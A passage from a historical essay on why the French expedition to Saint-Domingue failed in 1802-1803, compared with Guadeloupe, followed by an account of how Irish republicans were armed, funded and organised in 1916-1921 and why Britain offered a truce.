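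Children usually have a mild case of yellow fever, and anyone who survives is immune for life. Most adults who had grown up in the Caribbean or West Africa were therefore safe, unlike adults from Europe. Booss and Bia (2025), in *Science and the Deepening of Historical Knowledge*, cite blood studies in Africa as evidence that many of the enslaved would have acquired immunity. It is less certain whether people of African descent also inherited some protection. McNeill called inherited protection almost certain in his article *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires* (1999), but by 2013 he thought it probably untrue. His argument does not depend on it, since childhood infection was enough to give immunity.

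Immune people also protect their neighbours. A patient can infect mosquitoes for only three to six days, and a mosquito lives only a few weeks, so the virus survives only if infected mosquitoes keep biting people who can catch it. To use invented numbers, suppose each patient would lead to four new cases in a town where nobody was immune. If nine people in ten are immune, each patient leads to only 0.4 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. If thousands of newcomers arrive and the immune share falls to half, each patient leads to two, and cases double with every round. A port could therefore be fairly healthy until an army landed, and each shipload of reinforcements then added more people who could catch the virus.

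European armies had been dying this way in the Caribbean for more than a century. After England took Jamaica in 1655, very few of some fifty attempted invasions in tropical America succeeded, according to McNeill. A British force lost 70 per cent of the soldiers it landed at Cartagena, in what is now Colombia, in 1741. Another captured Havana in 1762 because the city surrendered after nine weeks, just as the fever took hold among the besiegers. For most of that time, the disease helped empires defend their colonies against one another. McNeill argues that from the 1770s it began to help colonial rebels instead, because the rebels, unlike the troops sent from Europe, had usually grown up with the local diseases.

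Leclerc made the epidemic worse. His health officers blamed bad air, but Girard points out that their advice to drain stagnant pools, isolate the sick and station troops in cooler places would have worked against mosquitoes too. Sailors were healthier at sea, and his admiral begged him to send the ships on cruises. Leclerc kept them in port, apparently so that sailors would run the same risks as his soldiers. Half the crew of the *Duguay-Trouin* died in one month. A Polish regiment landed in September, in the middle of the epidemic, and a year later one of its battalions had 20 of its 984 men left.

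Estimates of French deaths vary partly because the epidemic overwhelmed the hospital clerks. Murgueitio Manrique estimates that the fever killed at least 21,000 soldiers and sailors, half of the new arrivals. Girard cites an incomplete register that lists at least 32,000 dead from all causes in 1802 and 1803, and he considers accounts of 50,000 to 60,000 deaths reliable. McNeill thinks that disease killed more than 50,000 and combat only about 1,000. His combat figure looks low given the losses at Crête-à-Pierrot alone, but even if it were several times higher, disease would still account for most French deaths.

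### Did the rebels plan around the fever?

Toussaint expected the fever to help him. In an 1802 letter that the French captured, he told one of his generals that they were "waiting for the rainy season which will rid us of our enemies". Until then, he wrote, their only weapons were destruction and fire. Dessalines told his followers that the French would do well at first, but "soon they will fall ill and die like flies". McNeill adds that Toussaint had worked in a hospital while enslaved and signed his early letters as the rebels' chief doctor.

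Turner and Sapp (2023), in *Failure to Plan*, go further and claim that Toussaint used his medical knowledge to confine the French to ports where the disease was common. This is harder to believe, because his officers tried to burn the ports to keep the French from using them, and Leclerc's troops marched deep into the interior in February and March. Toussaint also surrendered just as the epidemic was starting. He may have meant to resume the war once the French were dying, and reportedly wrote to his officers from house arrest urging them to be ready, but Leclerc arrested him before he could act.

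Even people without special knowledge could see that newcomers would die in the rainy season. Bonaparte had hurried the fleet for that reason but, according to Halpern, greatly underestimated the fever despite warnings. The rebels probably planned simply to avoid a decisive defeat until summer. It was a good plan, though Toussaint himself could not carry it out.

McNeill argues that the disease's effect depended heavily on what people did, in reply to friends who accuse him of "mosquito determinism". People built the ports and plantations where the mosquitoes bred, and rebel commanders had to fight in a way that took advantage of the fever. He admits that he inferred much of what he says about mosquito behaviour, since nobody recorded it. Most of his argument rests on the high death rate among newcomers, which is much better documented.

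Fever could destroy a European army without bringing down a colony, as it did in Dutch Surinam. In the 1770s, communities of escaped slaves there grew strong enough to threaten the plantations, and the Dutch sent 1,600 soldiers against them. McNeill reports that only about 200 of the soldiers lived to return to Europe, but the expedition drove the rebels deeper into the forest, away from the plantations. The rebels survived but did not win independence.

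### The officers defect, October 1802

By summer Leclerc could not hold the colony without the black and mixed-race troops who had joined him in the spring. Murgueitio Manrique estimates that after the first months of fever and fighting, Leclerc had only about 3,000 healthy men and another 7,000 sick or wounded. Meanwhile, he was trying to disarm the population and relied on Dessalines and Christophe to help.

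Three pieces of news undermined this arrangement. Leclerc had deported Toussaint despite his surrender. A French law of 20 May 1802 kept slavery in the colonies where it had never really ended and, according to BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase*, allowed for its return elsewhere. In August, people in Saint-Domingue learned that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another French Caribbean colony. French frigates landed 1,500 black deportees from Guadeloupe at Le Cap, Girard reports, and rumours spread that Saint-Domingue would be next. Because Leclerc was afraid of losing his black soldiers, he did not officially restore slavery in Saint-Domingue.

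Plantation workers revolted before the generals did. Jean-Baptiste Sans-Souci led some of the most effective bands. He and many of his followers had been born in Africa. In October most of the officers of colour joined the revolt, including Dessalines, Christophe and Alexandre Pétion, a mixed-race officer who had arrived with Leclerc's fleet. The rebels were soon besieging Le Cap. Leclerc died of yellow fever at the start of November.

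This was a clear example of the problem Robinson described, and the fever made it worse. The fever had destroyed Leclerc's army, so he depended on the recruits and had no healthy troops to replace them when they deserted. Both the fever and the desertions raised F, the number of French troops he needed.

The recruits were never likely to stay loyal, because Leclerc had orders to deport their leaders. At least 640 officers of colour went into exile in France, and those who remained could see that helping him disarm the population would make them easier to remove.

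### Massacre and the need for labour

After the defections, Leclerc decided that he could hold the colony only by killing most of its people. He proposed to kill the entire adult black population in what he called a "war of extermination", according to BnF. In October his men drowned up to 4,000 black people at Le Cap, including civilians and a whole regiment of colonial troops. Donatien de Rochambeau, who took command after Leclerc's death, continued the drownings and bought dogs in Cuba to hunt rebels.

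Some naval officers resisted killing black prisoners. Philippe Willaumez, who commanded the ships in the west and south, asked his superior at Le Cap what to do with a shipload of them. His superior hinted that he should kill them. Willaumez either missed the hint or pretended to, and wrote back asking for food for the prisoners. Other captains secretly released prisoners elsewhere in the colony.

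The drownings were a local policy. Girard argues that Bonaparte and his navy minister, Denis Decrès, preferred to deport selected people, if only because massacres destroyed a valuable labour force. France had sent the expedition because it wanted sugar and coffee, and V would be close to zero without people to grow them. Leclerc was trying to reduce F, since killing the population would remove the need for a garrison.

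This protected people less than it might seem. At the rate slave ships had landed captives before the revolt, France could have replaced the colony's whole enslaved population in just over eleven years, so a government willing to wait could have killed the workers and bought others. Paris also did little to enforce its preference. Rochambeau kept his command throughout, and by mid-1803 Bonaparte and Decrès had stopped answering his letters. The massacres probably hurt the French most by convincing black soldiers that loyalty would not save them. Leclerc had Jacques Maurepas, a general who had stayed with the French, drowned with his family in Le Cap harbour.

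### Rochambeau's recovery, November 1802 to March 1803

The war continued after the defections. Cooler weather slowed the fever, fresh troops arrived from France, and Rochambeau used the navy to attack along the coast, retaking Port-de-Paix in the north. The French had withdrawn to the towns while the rebels held the hills and plains, but Halpern notes that the rebels were poor at siege warfare.

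The rebels were also fighting one another. The generals wanted to keep the plantations going under military discipline, while many of the independent bands wanted small farms of their own in the hills. These bands had fought the French while Christophe and Dessalines were still serving Leclerc, and some now refused to obey the two generals. Christophe had Sans-Souci, one of the bands' leaders, killed in 1803.

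In March 1803 a French attack on Petit-Goâve failed badly, and the fever returned. By the end of spring Dessalines had united most of the rebels, including the former colonial army, the mixed-race forces of the south and the leaders of many independent bands. The war with Britain did not resume until May, so the French position was deteriorating before the British intervened.

### The British blockade, June to November 1803

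Decrès warned Rochambeau in March that war was coming. Rochambeau and his admiral replied that unless the French had a strong fleet there, the British would blockade the ports, the rebels would get supplies from Jamaica, and the colony would be lost. Decrès ordered most of the large warships home anyway.

The admiral was right. In two weeks of June and July the British captured 45 French ships, and from 1 July they blockaded Le Cap. They also stopped neutral merchants from feeding the garrisons. Girard writes that control of the sea let the British sell ammunition and powder to the rebels and help them from the water as the rebels took one port after another.

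British and American merchants had been selling weapons to the rebels since 1802, but that was private trade. From the summer of 1803, the British navy deliberately supported rebel attacks, which made Britain a patron by the first test. Britain had its own reasons for fighting France, and only five years earlier it had given up its own attempt to conquer the colony.

The towns fell quickly after July. On 18 November Dessalines defeated the French at Vertières, outside Le Cap, and Rochambeau agreed to leave. He put his last 3,900 troops aboard ship and sailed on 30 November. (Girard's article misdates the evacuation to 1802.) The British captured the whole fleet and took the men to Jamaica, where they already held 4,200 French prisoners. Several thousand more soldiers escaped to Cuba. Dessalines declared the independence of Haiti on 1 January 1804.

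The rebels and civilians suffered even more than the French. According to Halpern, the expedition killed about 100,000 people in the colony, which by the end of the war had lost half of its 1789 population. McNeill's point about immunity concerns soldiers dying of fever, and it can obscure how much the winners suffered.

### Guadeloupe, 1802

A similar population in Guadeloupe faced many of the same pressures and lost. France had abolished slavery there in 1794 too, and officers of colour had taken control by pushing out the men sent from France. During the same peace with Britain, Bonaparte sent a smaller expedition under General Antoine Richepanse, which reached the island in May 1802. Louis Delgrès, an officer of mixed descent who led the resistance, killed himself during the reconquest, and the French gradually restored slavery.

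Yellow fever broke out in Guadeloupe as well. Richepanse died of it on 3 September, but he had already won. Leclerc had also beaten the main rebel army before the worst of the epidemic, so timing alone does not explain why the results differed. Guadeloupe is less than a tenth the size of Saint-Domingue and had far fewer people, so France needed far fewer troops to control it and the rebels had less land to retreat into. Toussaint's officers had spent a decade building a large army, and they brought trained soldiers when they changed sides in October.

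People in Saint-Domingue rose partly because they knew that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe after winning there, a warning that Delgrès and his followers never had. France might have kept both colonies if it had waited to restore slavery in Guadeloupe until Leclerc had finished disarming Saint-Domingue.

### Without the fever, the defections or the British war

Without yellow fever, France would probably have won in 1802. Leclerc had beaten Toussaint before the epidemic, and a healthy army of 20,000 or more could have removed the black officers instead of relying on them. The news from Guadeloupe would still have caused revolts, but the rebels would have faced many more troops. Even so, the army might not have kept the colony for good, because it would still have needed food from overseas when Britain went back to war in 1803, and a British blockade could have starved it.

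If the officers of colour had stayed loyal in October, the French could probably have held Le Cap and much of the countryside until reinforcements arrived. The plantation workers and independent bands would have gone on fighting, but without most of the trained troops and experienced commanders. The officers' loyalty is harder to imagine because France gave them such good reasons to leave. They would probably have stayed only if Bonaparte had guaranteed emancipation and let them keep their commands. But Toussaint had already offered to govern the colony under the French flag on roughly those terms, and Bonaparte sent the expedition because he would not accept them.

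It is less clear what would have happened if Britain had stayed at peace. BnF describes Rochambeau's position as critical early in 1803 and says that Bonaparte gave up his American plans when it became obvious that the expedition was doomed. Halpern describes the same months as a relative respite for the French. Both accounts fit a long stalemate in which France kept some ports while each year's reinforcements died of fever. By 1803 Decrès was filling ships with deserters, invalids and foreign troops. Bonaparte might eventually have stopped paying for the expedition, or he might have held Le Cap for years. War with Britain made the French defeat faster and more complete, but it came too late to explain why France had lost most of the countryside.

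Britain may have had its largest effect before the expedition. Its navy prevented France from sending a large army until October 1801, and from sending more troops after May 1803. In the nineteen months between, the French reconquered the colony, lost most of it again and started to recover. The spring of 1802, when the rebels lost, is therefore the best evidence from Saint-Domingue for judging a revolt without outside leverage. But it covers only three months, during which Toussaint's own people were divided.

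### Why France did not return

Bonaparte had soldiers to spare after 1803 but could not easily get them across the Atlantic. Girard calculates that the navy lost 8,000 sailors in the expedition, about 6,000 more than it would normally have lost, when France had only 80,000 in all. By comparison, the French and Spanish together lost 4,400 men at Trafalgar. France kept troops in Santo Domingo, the eastern part of the island, and Dessalines failed to drive them out in 1805. But when a French squadron came to resupply them in 1806, the British captured or burned five of its ships of the line, and the last French troops left in 1809.

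The colony was also worth much less. The war had ruined its overseas trade, and France could not restore the plantations without re-enslaving people who now had weapons and an army. Bonaparte had planned to supply Saint-Domingue with food and timber from Louisiana, which he had recovered from Spain. As France was losing Saint-Domingue and another war with Britain was starting, he sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803.

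In 1804 Dessalines ordered the massacre of most of the remaining white colonists, partly because he feared they might encourage Bonaparte to send another expedition. More than 3,000 people died, including women and children.

France continued to regard Haiti as a rebel colony for two decades. In 1825 King Charles X recognised its independence in exchange for 150 million francs. Bonaparte's treasury minister had once estimated the damage to the colony at twice that sum. France reduced the debt to 90 million in 1838, but Haiti did not finish paying until 1947. The indemnity gave France some of the money it had hoped to make from Saint-Domingue, without having to pay for an army to hold the colony. In 2003 Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, demanded the money back with compound interest, arguing that the payments were the root cause of Haiti's economic problems, but France refused.

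## Ireland, 1916 to spring 1921: how the rebels were armed, paid for and organised

Irish republicans spent more than a century looking for a foreign patron. The United Irishmen, a movement of the 1790s inspired by the American and French revolutions, were the first to try. They planned a mass uprising with French support (Rast 2011, *Tactics, Politics, and Propaganda in the Irish War of Independence, 1917-1921*). A French fleet carrying about 14,000 soldiers reached the south-west coast in December 1796, but storms kept them from landing. In 1798 the British secret service goaded the United Irishmen into rising too early, and the army defeated their scattered outbreaks one at a time. About 1,000 French soldiers landed that August, after most of the rebels had lost, and the British soon defeated them too.

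France counts as a patron in 1798 because it delivered soldiers, but they were few and late. Republicans rose again in 1803, 1848 and 1867 without foreign troops, and these risings also failed. Each time, in Rast's account, the British government infiltrated the movement, provoked it into open revolt and crushed it with superior force. Because the British already knew the rebels' plans, foreign soldiers were of limited use.

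The Irish Republican Brotherhood (IRB), a secret society founded in the 1850s, planned another rising during the First World War. Parliament had passed Home Rule in 1914, which would have given Ireland its own legislature within the United Kingdom, but had suspended it until the war ended. Most of the Irish Volunteers, a nationalist militia, supported the British war effort. About 10,000 did not, and a group of IRB men among them asked Germany for weapons. Germany sent a ship with about 20,000 rifles, but the Royal Navy intercepted it off County Kerry in April 1916 and the crew sank the ship. The Volunteers' chief of staff, Eoin MacNeill, tried to call off the rising, but the plotters went ahead in Dublin on Easter Monday and surrendered within a week.

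By the first test, Germany was only a would-be patron in 1916, since none of its rifles reached the rebels. The rifles would have mattered most outside Dublin, where the few risings collapsed even sooner than Dublin's.

### How Sinn Féin won the 1918 election

The British army shot fifteen of the leaders and arrested more than 3,000 people, many of whom had nothing to do with the rising. According to 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Conflict (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2016), Irish opinion turned in the rebels' favour first because of these executions and then because talks on Home Rule failed. David Lloyd George, soon to be prime minister, had persuaded nationalists and unionists to accept a plan that excluded six counties of Ulster, the northern province, from Home Rule for the rest of the war. He was deliberately vague about what would happen afterwards, and the plan's opponents used this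 to wreck it.

Sinn Féin, a small nationalist party that the public associated with the rising, began to win by-elections in 1917. Éamon de Valera, the only senior rebel commander to escape execution, won East Clare for the party with more than 70 per cent of the vote.

Germany then helped the republicans unintentionally. Its offensive on the Western Front in the spring of 1918 left Britain desperate for soldiers, and in April the government passed a law allowing it to conscript Irishmen. Sinn Féin led a campaign of opposition that united every kind of Irish nationalist. The government never enforced the law, but the attempt to impose conscription ruined the moderate Irish Parliamentary Party, which had supported the war. In the general election of December 1918, Sinn Féin won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats.

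The First World War gave the republicans outside leverage, though in an unusual way. It led the British government to demand conscription in Ireland, which most Irish people would not accept, and this gave the republicans an electoral majority they had lacked in 1798 and 1916. The war did not force Britain to withdraw troops from Ireland in 1918.

### A rival government

Sinn Féin's members refused to sit at Westminster. On 21 January 1919 they met in Dublin as Dáil Éireann, the Assembly of Ireland, and declared independence. The same day, Volunteers in County Tipperary killed two policemen. The Dáil's members disagreed about whether to use violence, and for most of 1919 there was little of it. The Volunteers gradually became known as the Irish Republican Army (IRA).

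The British government outlawed the Dáil in September 1919, but it kept working underground and took over much of the governing of Ireland. Sinn Féin won control of most local councils in 1920, and these councils pledged allegiance to the Dáil instead of the Crown's administration at Dublin Castle. The Dáil set up its own courts, and Volunteers acted as their police. People who took their disputes to these courts were accepting the Dáil's authority, and Dublin Castle was less and less able to stop them.

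Michael Collins, the Dáil's finance minister, paid for this government by selling bonds. *Shadow of a Taxman* (Adams 2018) gives the fullest account of the money. The Dáil promised to repay its lenders only after British forces had left and other countries had recognised the Irish Republic. Members of Sinn Féin and the IRA sold the bonds door to door. British authorities suppressed 22 newspapers for trying to advertise the bonds and arrested many of the collectors, which gave the loan free publicity. By July 1920 the National Loan had raised about £370,000 from 140,000 people. On the surviving subscriber lists, most lenders were farmers and the median age was 48, so they were a good deal older and more settled than the young men doing the fighting.

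### The collapse of the police

Britain governed the Irish countryside through the Royal Irish Constabulary (RIC), an armed force of about 9,500 men who lived in small barracks in towns and villages. Most were Irish, and most were Catholic. They were local recruits in Robinson's sense, and they knew everyone in their districts.

In April 1919 the Dáil called on the public to shun the police, and in many places neighbours stopped speaking to them and shopkeepers stopped serving them. Towards the end of the year the IRA began to attack police barracks in force, both for political reasons and because the RIC was the easiest source of guns. By early 1920 the IRA had destroyed many barracks and the police had abandoned many more, which the National Army Museum considers an important rebel victory because it removed British authority from large parts of the country. Hundreds of constables resigned.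 The rest moved into fewer, stronger posts, which they could protect only by leaving whole districts to the rebels, like the armies that Mack described.

Britain had to replace these men with outsiders. It recruited former British soldiers as constables and former officers for a mobile force, the Auxiliary Division. People called the new constables the Black and Tans after their mismatched uniforms. The recruits had little training and did not know the country. When the IRA killed some of them, others took revenge by burning homes and shops and murdering suspects. The cabinet secretary, Maurice Hankey, wrote that the government "more or less winked at" the reprisals. The reprisals drove still more people towards the rebels.

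The replacements were also expensive. IRA headquarters analysed British accounts that Collins had obtained. According to Adams, these showed RIC spending rising from £367,901 in the year to June 1920 to £3.4 million the following year. The first figure comes to less than £40 a man, far below a constable's pay, so it must leave something out, and the true increase was smaller. Even so, spending had certainly risen a great deal, although the force could now do much less.

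The IRA had far less success in the north-east, where most people were Protestants who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. Britain could still find local recruits there, and in 1920 it created the Ulster Special Constabulary, an almost entirely Protestant force that served only in the six counties of the future Northern Ireland. The IRA was fighting the same government there as in the rest of Ireland, and any foreign pressure on that government was the same too. Policing was not the only difference, since most northerners opposed the rebels' aim, but the contrast suggests how much the loss of the RIC mattered elsewhere.

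### Collins's spies and the flying columns

In earlier risings the British had known what the rebels were planning. Collins, the IRA's director of intelligence as well as finance minister, reversed this. He recruited informants inside the police and Dublin Castle and formed a small group of gunmen, the Squad, to kill the detectives who knew the republicans by sight. In December 1919 republicans almost killed Lord French, the head of the British administration.

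The British rebuilt their intelligence service in 1920. On the morning of 21 November, Collins's men killed fourteen people in Dublin whom they knew or believed to be British agents. That afternoon police fired into the crowd at a Gaelic football match and killed fourteen civilians.

In the countryside the IRA formed "flying columns", small groups of full-time fighters who moved on foot, slept in sympathisers' houses and ambushed patrols. On 28 November 1920 one column destroyed a patrol of Auxiliaries in County Cork and took no prisoners. The army and police responded by travelling in armoured vehicles and sweeping the countryside, and the IRA used more mines. Both sides also chose easier victims. Crown forces killed more prisoners and suspects, and the IRA shot more people it accused of informing.

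Headquarters in Dublin never fully controlled these units. Rast argues that it considered the political effect of each kind of attack when setting policy, but that its command structure was disjointed and overburdened. Weak central control had advantages, because the British could capture a column or a commander without stopping the other units.

### Fighters, rifles and deaths

By the early summer of 1921 the IRA had about 2,000 active fighters, 569 rifles, 477 revolvers and 20 bullets for each rifle, according to the historian Paul McMahon's figures in The Irish Times' *The number who died for Irish freedom was small*. More than 4,000 members were in jail, including 19 brigade commanders. The rifle count may well be too low, because nobody could take an exact inventory of a secret army and local units had reasons to hide weapons from headquarters, but every account describes a severe shortage.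 In 1916 Germany had tried to send perhaps thirty-five times as many rifles.

The British had about 50,000 soldiers and 15,000 police in Ireland by then, more than thirty for every active rebel fighter. Even so, their senior commanders were asking for more men.

The standard source on deaths is now *The Dead of the Irish Revolution* (2020), in which Eunan O'Halpin and Daithí Ó Corráin tried to identify everyone who died in the political violence. In an article for RTÉ, Ó Corráin gave the totals as 504 in 1916 and 2,346 between 1917 and 1921. University College Cork's *Civilian Fatalities 1922-23* reports that 919 of the 1917–21 deaths were civilians. Its companion page, *Republican Fatalities 1922-23*, gives 491 republicans killed fighting Crown forces, which leaves about 930 soldiers and police. The National Army Museum still gives an older total of around 1,400 deaths for the whole war.

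The new count has mistakes. Ó Ruairc, reviewing *The Dead of the Irish Revolution*, finds several in his native County Clare, including killings by soldiers that the book attributes to the police. The book also omits an eight-year-old girl who died because of army reprisals, and lists a British agent as killed in July 1921 who had escaped abroad. His complaints are mostly about who killed whom, and they would not change the totals much.

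On these figures the IRA killed more people in uniform than it lost, but it came nowhere near destroying the British army. The Irish had no help from disease, as the rebels in Saint-Domingue had from yellow fever, so they had to make Ireland hard to hold almost entirely by their own efforts.

### American money

De Valera went to the United States in June 1919 and stayed for eighteen months. Between January and October 1920 his mission raised more than $5.1 million from 276,219 people. Adams, citing another historian, describes this as the largest sum an Irish movement had ever collected there. Adams matched a sample of Manhattan subscribers to the census and found that 71 per cent were born in Ireland and another 17 per cent had at least one Irish-born parent. Many were manual workers or domestic servants, and the typical subscription was $10.

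Adams argues that by selling bonds instead of asking for donations, de Valera made the Dáil look more like the government of a real state. The mission accepted American war bonds as payment at face value. People who bought the Irish bonds also became publicly identified with the republic, much as the Irish subscribers did.

Getting the money to Ireland was much harder. American firms posted cheques disguised as legacies to a firm of solicitors. Other drafts went to imaginary guests at a London hotel, and Carmelite priests carried cash across the Atlantic. By August 1920 only about $300,000 had been sent, and Collins called the figures "nothing short of being disastrous". By the end of September the mission had collected $4.4 million but transferred less than $700,000 to Dublin, part of it in American bonds. It had already spent almost $1 million in the United States and was keeping the rest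 there. At 1920 exchange rates, $700,000 was worth about £200,000, so Irish subscribers had by then provided considerably more of the Dáil's money in Ireland than Americans had.

Some of the delay in sending the money to Ireland was deliberate. James O'Mara, de Valera's finance director in New York, thought the pound would keep falling, so each dollar would buy more pounds if he waited. He also worried about British raids on Irish banks. About $3 million was still in America in the summer of 1921.

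The Dáil also funded political work. In June 1920 it authorised de Valera to spend $500,000 in connection with the American presidential election. By then he was in a bitter quarrel with the leaders of the main Irish-American organisation, the Friends of Irish Freedom, who accused him of misusing the bond money. In November he founded a rival organisation, which soon outgrew theirs.

A separate charity, the American Committee for Relief in Ireland, raised another $5.2 million, mostly after March 1921, for people whose homes and livelihoods the war had destroyed. President Warren Harding wrote in its support. The Dáil insisted that one of its ministers attend meetings of the Irish White Cross, which distributed the money. Relief for families must have made it easier for districts to go on sheltering the IRA, but the fund was not a military one, and the money did not come from the American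 government.

### Weapons from abroad

Adams thinks much of the bond money reached Ireland as arms and ammunition, again with the help of Carmelite priests. Irish dockworkers in New York were also important to the smuggling. He gives no total for the weapons, but the shortages of 1921 suggest it was small.

Larger schemes to import weapons failed. In early 1921 the IRA planned to ship weapons from Genoa to the coast of Cork, but the plan collapsed. That June, American customs officers seized nearly 500 Thompson sub-machine guns on a ship in New Jersey, almost as many weapons as the IRA had rifles, by McMahon's count. The republicans could afford the guns, but no government would let the shipments leave port.

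### The search for recognition

The Dáil had appealed for recognition on the day it first met. It sent Seán T. O'Kelly to Paris, where the victors of the world war were drawing up the peace treaties, to ask for a hearing. In June 1919 the American Senate voted 60 to 1 to ask the American delegates to obtain one. President Woodrow Wilson told a group of Irish Americans that the four leading powers had agreed not to hear any small nation unless all four consented. Britain was one of the four, so the conference never heard the Irish.

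De Valera sought support from both major American parties in the summer of 1920. A Republican Party committee rejected his resolution for recognition of the Irish Republic by twelve votes to one. It narrowly accepted a rival resolution that only expressed sympathy, but the party dropped it because the two Irish delegations could not agree. The Democrats offered a vague statement in favour of self-government that did not mention Ireland.

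Soviet Russia was a more promising potential patron, since Britain had sent troops against it. Irish and Soviet envoys in the United States drafted a treaty in 1920, and de Valera's colleague Harry Boland lent the Soviet mission $20,000, with Russian jewels as security. That loan is the only material help on record between the two sides. Patrick McCartan then went to Moscow to seek recognition, but the Soviet government signed a trade agreement with Britain in March 1921 and did not want to endanger it.

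Argentina also refused to recognise the republic. Its foreign minister met the Dáil's envoy, Laurence Ginnell, privately at his house in August 1921 and told him that Argentina could not be the first country to do so. A bond drive there raised about $14,000 from twenty subscribers. Wealthy Irish Argentines sold their cattle to Britain and had a great deal to lose.

### Did Ireland have a patron?

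No state armed, financed or recognised the Irish rebels in 1919–21, so Ireland passes the first test as an unsponsored victory. The strongest objection is that the United States let de Valera tour the country and raise millions for a war against a friendly government, which Reider would count as external support. But the American government gave the rebels no money, seized weapons meant for them and refused to recognise them. The Senate's vote was diplomatic backing of a sort, but it was not binding, and the president did not get the Irish their hearing.

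In 1921 the IRA had 20 bullets for each rifle, while about $3 million lay in American banks and bonds. Irish Americans could send money, but they could not open arsenals and ports to the rebels as a state could, and as Spain had done in Saint-Domingue. Their great advantage over subscribers in Ireland was that they lived outside British jurisdiction. The British could protest about a bond collector in Boston but could not arrest him, as they could in Longford.

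### Could the campaign have lasted without American money?

The University of Notre Dame's *Robin Adams on the Role of the Diaspora* (2023) calls the diaspora's role in the outcome indispensable. Adams himself writes that the war could have ended very differently without the American subscribers. He quotes Ernest Blythe, the Irish finance minister, who said in 1923 that there would have been no Free State without the loan's subscribers. But Blythe was asking for the lenders to be repaid at the time, and he was referring to Irish subscribers as well as American ones.

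Adams's own figures suggest that the fighting was cheap. An account of the Dáil's "home funds" shows £6,291 spent on defence in the last eight months of 1920 and £39,450 in the first half of 1921. The National Loan had raised eight times the total of these two sums. The account probably leaves out weapons that the mission bought in America, and it certainly does not cover everything that local units spent. From late 1920 many units raised their own money through an "arms fund levy" on farmers, and seized cattle from those who refused to pay. The levy made the IRA unpopular, and it shows that Dublin was not giving the units enough, despite all the money in New York.

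The rival government cost more. Over the same fourteen months it spent about £209,000 from home funds, calculated from Adams's percentages, and it had also put £200,000 into a land bank. Together these exceeded the entire National Loan. Without American money, Collins would have had to give up the bank or cut the administration heavily, and he was already expecting a deficit in the second half of 1921.

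Without American money, the IRA could therefore probably have kept fighting until the summer of 1921, though it would have had even fewer weapons and needed to take more money from farmers by force. The Dáil would have found it much harder to act as a government, and harder still to control the IRA, because it controlled the units mainly by paying them. A poorer movement might have survived as scattered bands of gunmen, but Britain would have had less reason to negotiate with it.

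## Ireland, 1921: why Britain offered a truce and a treaty

On 12 May 1921 the British Cabinet voted nine to five against offering the Irish rebels a truce. The IRA won no major battle in the following weeks, but on 24 June the prime minister, David Lloyd George, invited Éamon de Valera to London, and on 11 July most of the fighting stopped.

Some British officials had wanted to negotiate for over a year. According to Dorney's *An unnecessary number of graves?*, the senior civil servants London sent to Dublin in the spring of 1920 soon recommended dominion status. The two sides almost agreed on a ceasefire that December, when an Australian bishop, Joseph Clune, carried messages between Lloyd George, Michael Collins and Arthur Griffith, the acting head of the Dáil's government. Lloyd George insisted that the IRA give up its weapons first, and Collins and Griffith refused. The British commander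 in Ireland, Sir Nevil Macready, said that nationwide martial law could break the rebels. Lloyd George chose to keep fighting, and well over a thousand more people died.

### Wilson's battalions

Britain's army was shrinking as the war in Ireland grew. Conscription ended in March 1920, and the war minister, Winston Churchill, expected the new volunteer army to have about 220,000 men, not counting those in India (Hansard, *Mr. Churchill's Statement*).

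Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the army, thought this was too few troops. His diary, quoted at length in Callwell's *Field-Marshal Sir Henry Wilson* (1927), is a partisan source, because he wanted to crush the rebellion and despised the ministers he served. It is still the best record of how many troops he had and where he thought they should go.

On 28 July 1920 Wilson counted 40 infantry battalions in Ireland and 28 in England. A battalion had about 1,000 men at full strength, but many had far fewer. He expected Macready to ask for eight to ten more, and for another nine if the government declared martial law. That would leave ten battalions of Guards in England and ten others, eight of which were either very weak or due to go to India.

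Churchill gave Parliament a fuller picture on 30 November 1920, as Hansard (1920) records:

| Where British soldiers were | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 50,000 |
| Rest of the United Kingdom | 103,000 |
| India and Aden | 64,000 |
| Egypt, Palestine, Black Sea, Mesopotamia, north-west Persia | 43,400 |
| The Rhine | 13,100 |
| Elsewhere | 21,500 |
| Total | 295,000 |

In July 1920 Wilson ranked the five places where he wanted to concentrate the army: England, Ireland, Egypt, India and Mesopotamia (now Iraq). He had warned in May, in a note held by the Qatar Digital Library, that he could not reduce the garrisons in the Middle East. A revolt in Mesopotamia then drew in 19 battalions from India by September. The general there asked for two more divisions, but India had none to spare. At the end of the year Wilson regarded the battalions on the Rhine as his only reserve for Ireland.

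Wilson put England first because he feared a general strike, perhaps even a revolution. In September 1920 the miners were threatening to strike, and railway and transport workers might have joined them. Wilson planned to bring ten battalions back from Ireland if they did. Macready replied that the Irish police would then resign and he would have to "put up the shutters". Wilson asked the Cabinet whether it wished to gamble with England or Ireland.

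The miners did strike at the end of March 1921. Callwell reports that Wilson had hoped to send 12 to 16 more battalions to Ireland that spring. Instead he moved four from Ireland to Liverpool. The other unions backed down in mid-April, but the miners stayed on strike until July.

Most of these demands came from people Britain already governed, including its own workers. Britain was also watching Turkey and Soviet Russia, but it was not at war with a rival of similar strength. In the holding-cost inequality, the demands raised r, the value of each soldier elsewhere, as such a war would have.

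Some of the shortage was the Cabinet's own choice. In May 1921 it sent six battalions to Silesia, where Germans and Poles were disputing the border, although Wilson wanted them for Ireland. Later that month one minister told colleagues that holding Constantinople was far more important than holding Ireland. Britain had raised an army of millions only a few years earlier. It could have found more soldiers for Ireland, but only by giving up other commitments or asking voters to accept conscription again.

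### Macready's deadline and the plan for martial law

Britain had about 56,000 soldiers in Ireland in April 1921, according to Hansard (1921). On 23 May Macready told Wilson and the new war minister, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, that it would be neither wise nor safe to keep them there for another winter in the same conditions. RTÉ's *Summer 1921* reports that he advised the Cabinet to relieve the whole garrison by October. He knew the army had no troops to replace it with, and he would not promise victory by then even with reinforcements. Wilson endorsed the report.

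Both men attended the Cabinet meeting on 24 May (The National Archives, 1921), where ministers agreed to send Ireland as many troops as possible. On 2 June ministers secretly adopted a plan to rule the 26 counties outside Northern Ireland as a Crown colony under martial law if Sinn Féin's members had not taken their seats in a new southern parliament by 12 July. Another 18 battalions would go to Ireland. The army would close the ports and sweep the countryside, with support from aircraft and the navy. Macready estimated that the army might have to execute 100 republicans a week. It had executed 14 people under martial law in the south in the first half of 1921, according to Ainsworth's *British Security Policy in Ireland, 1920-1921*.

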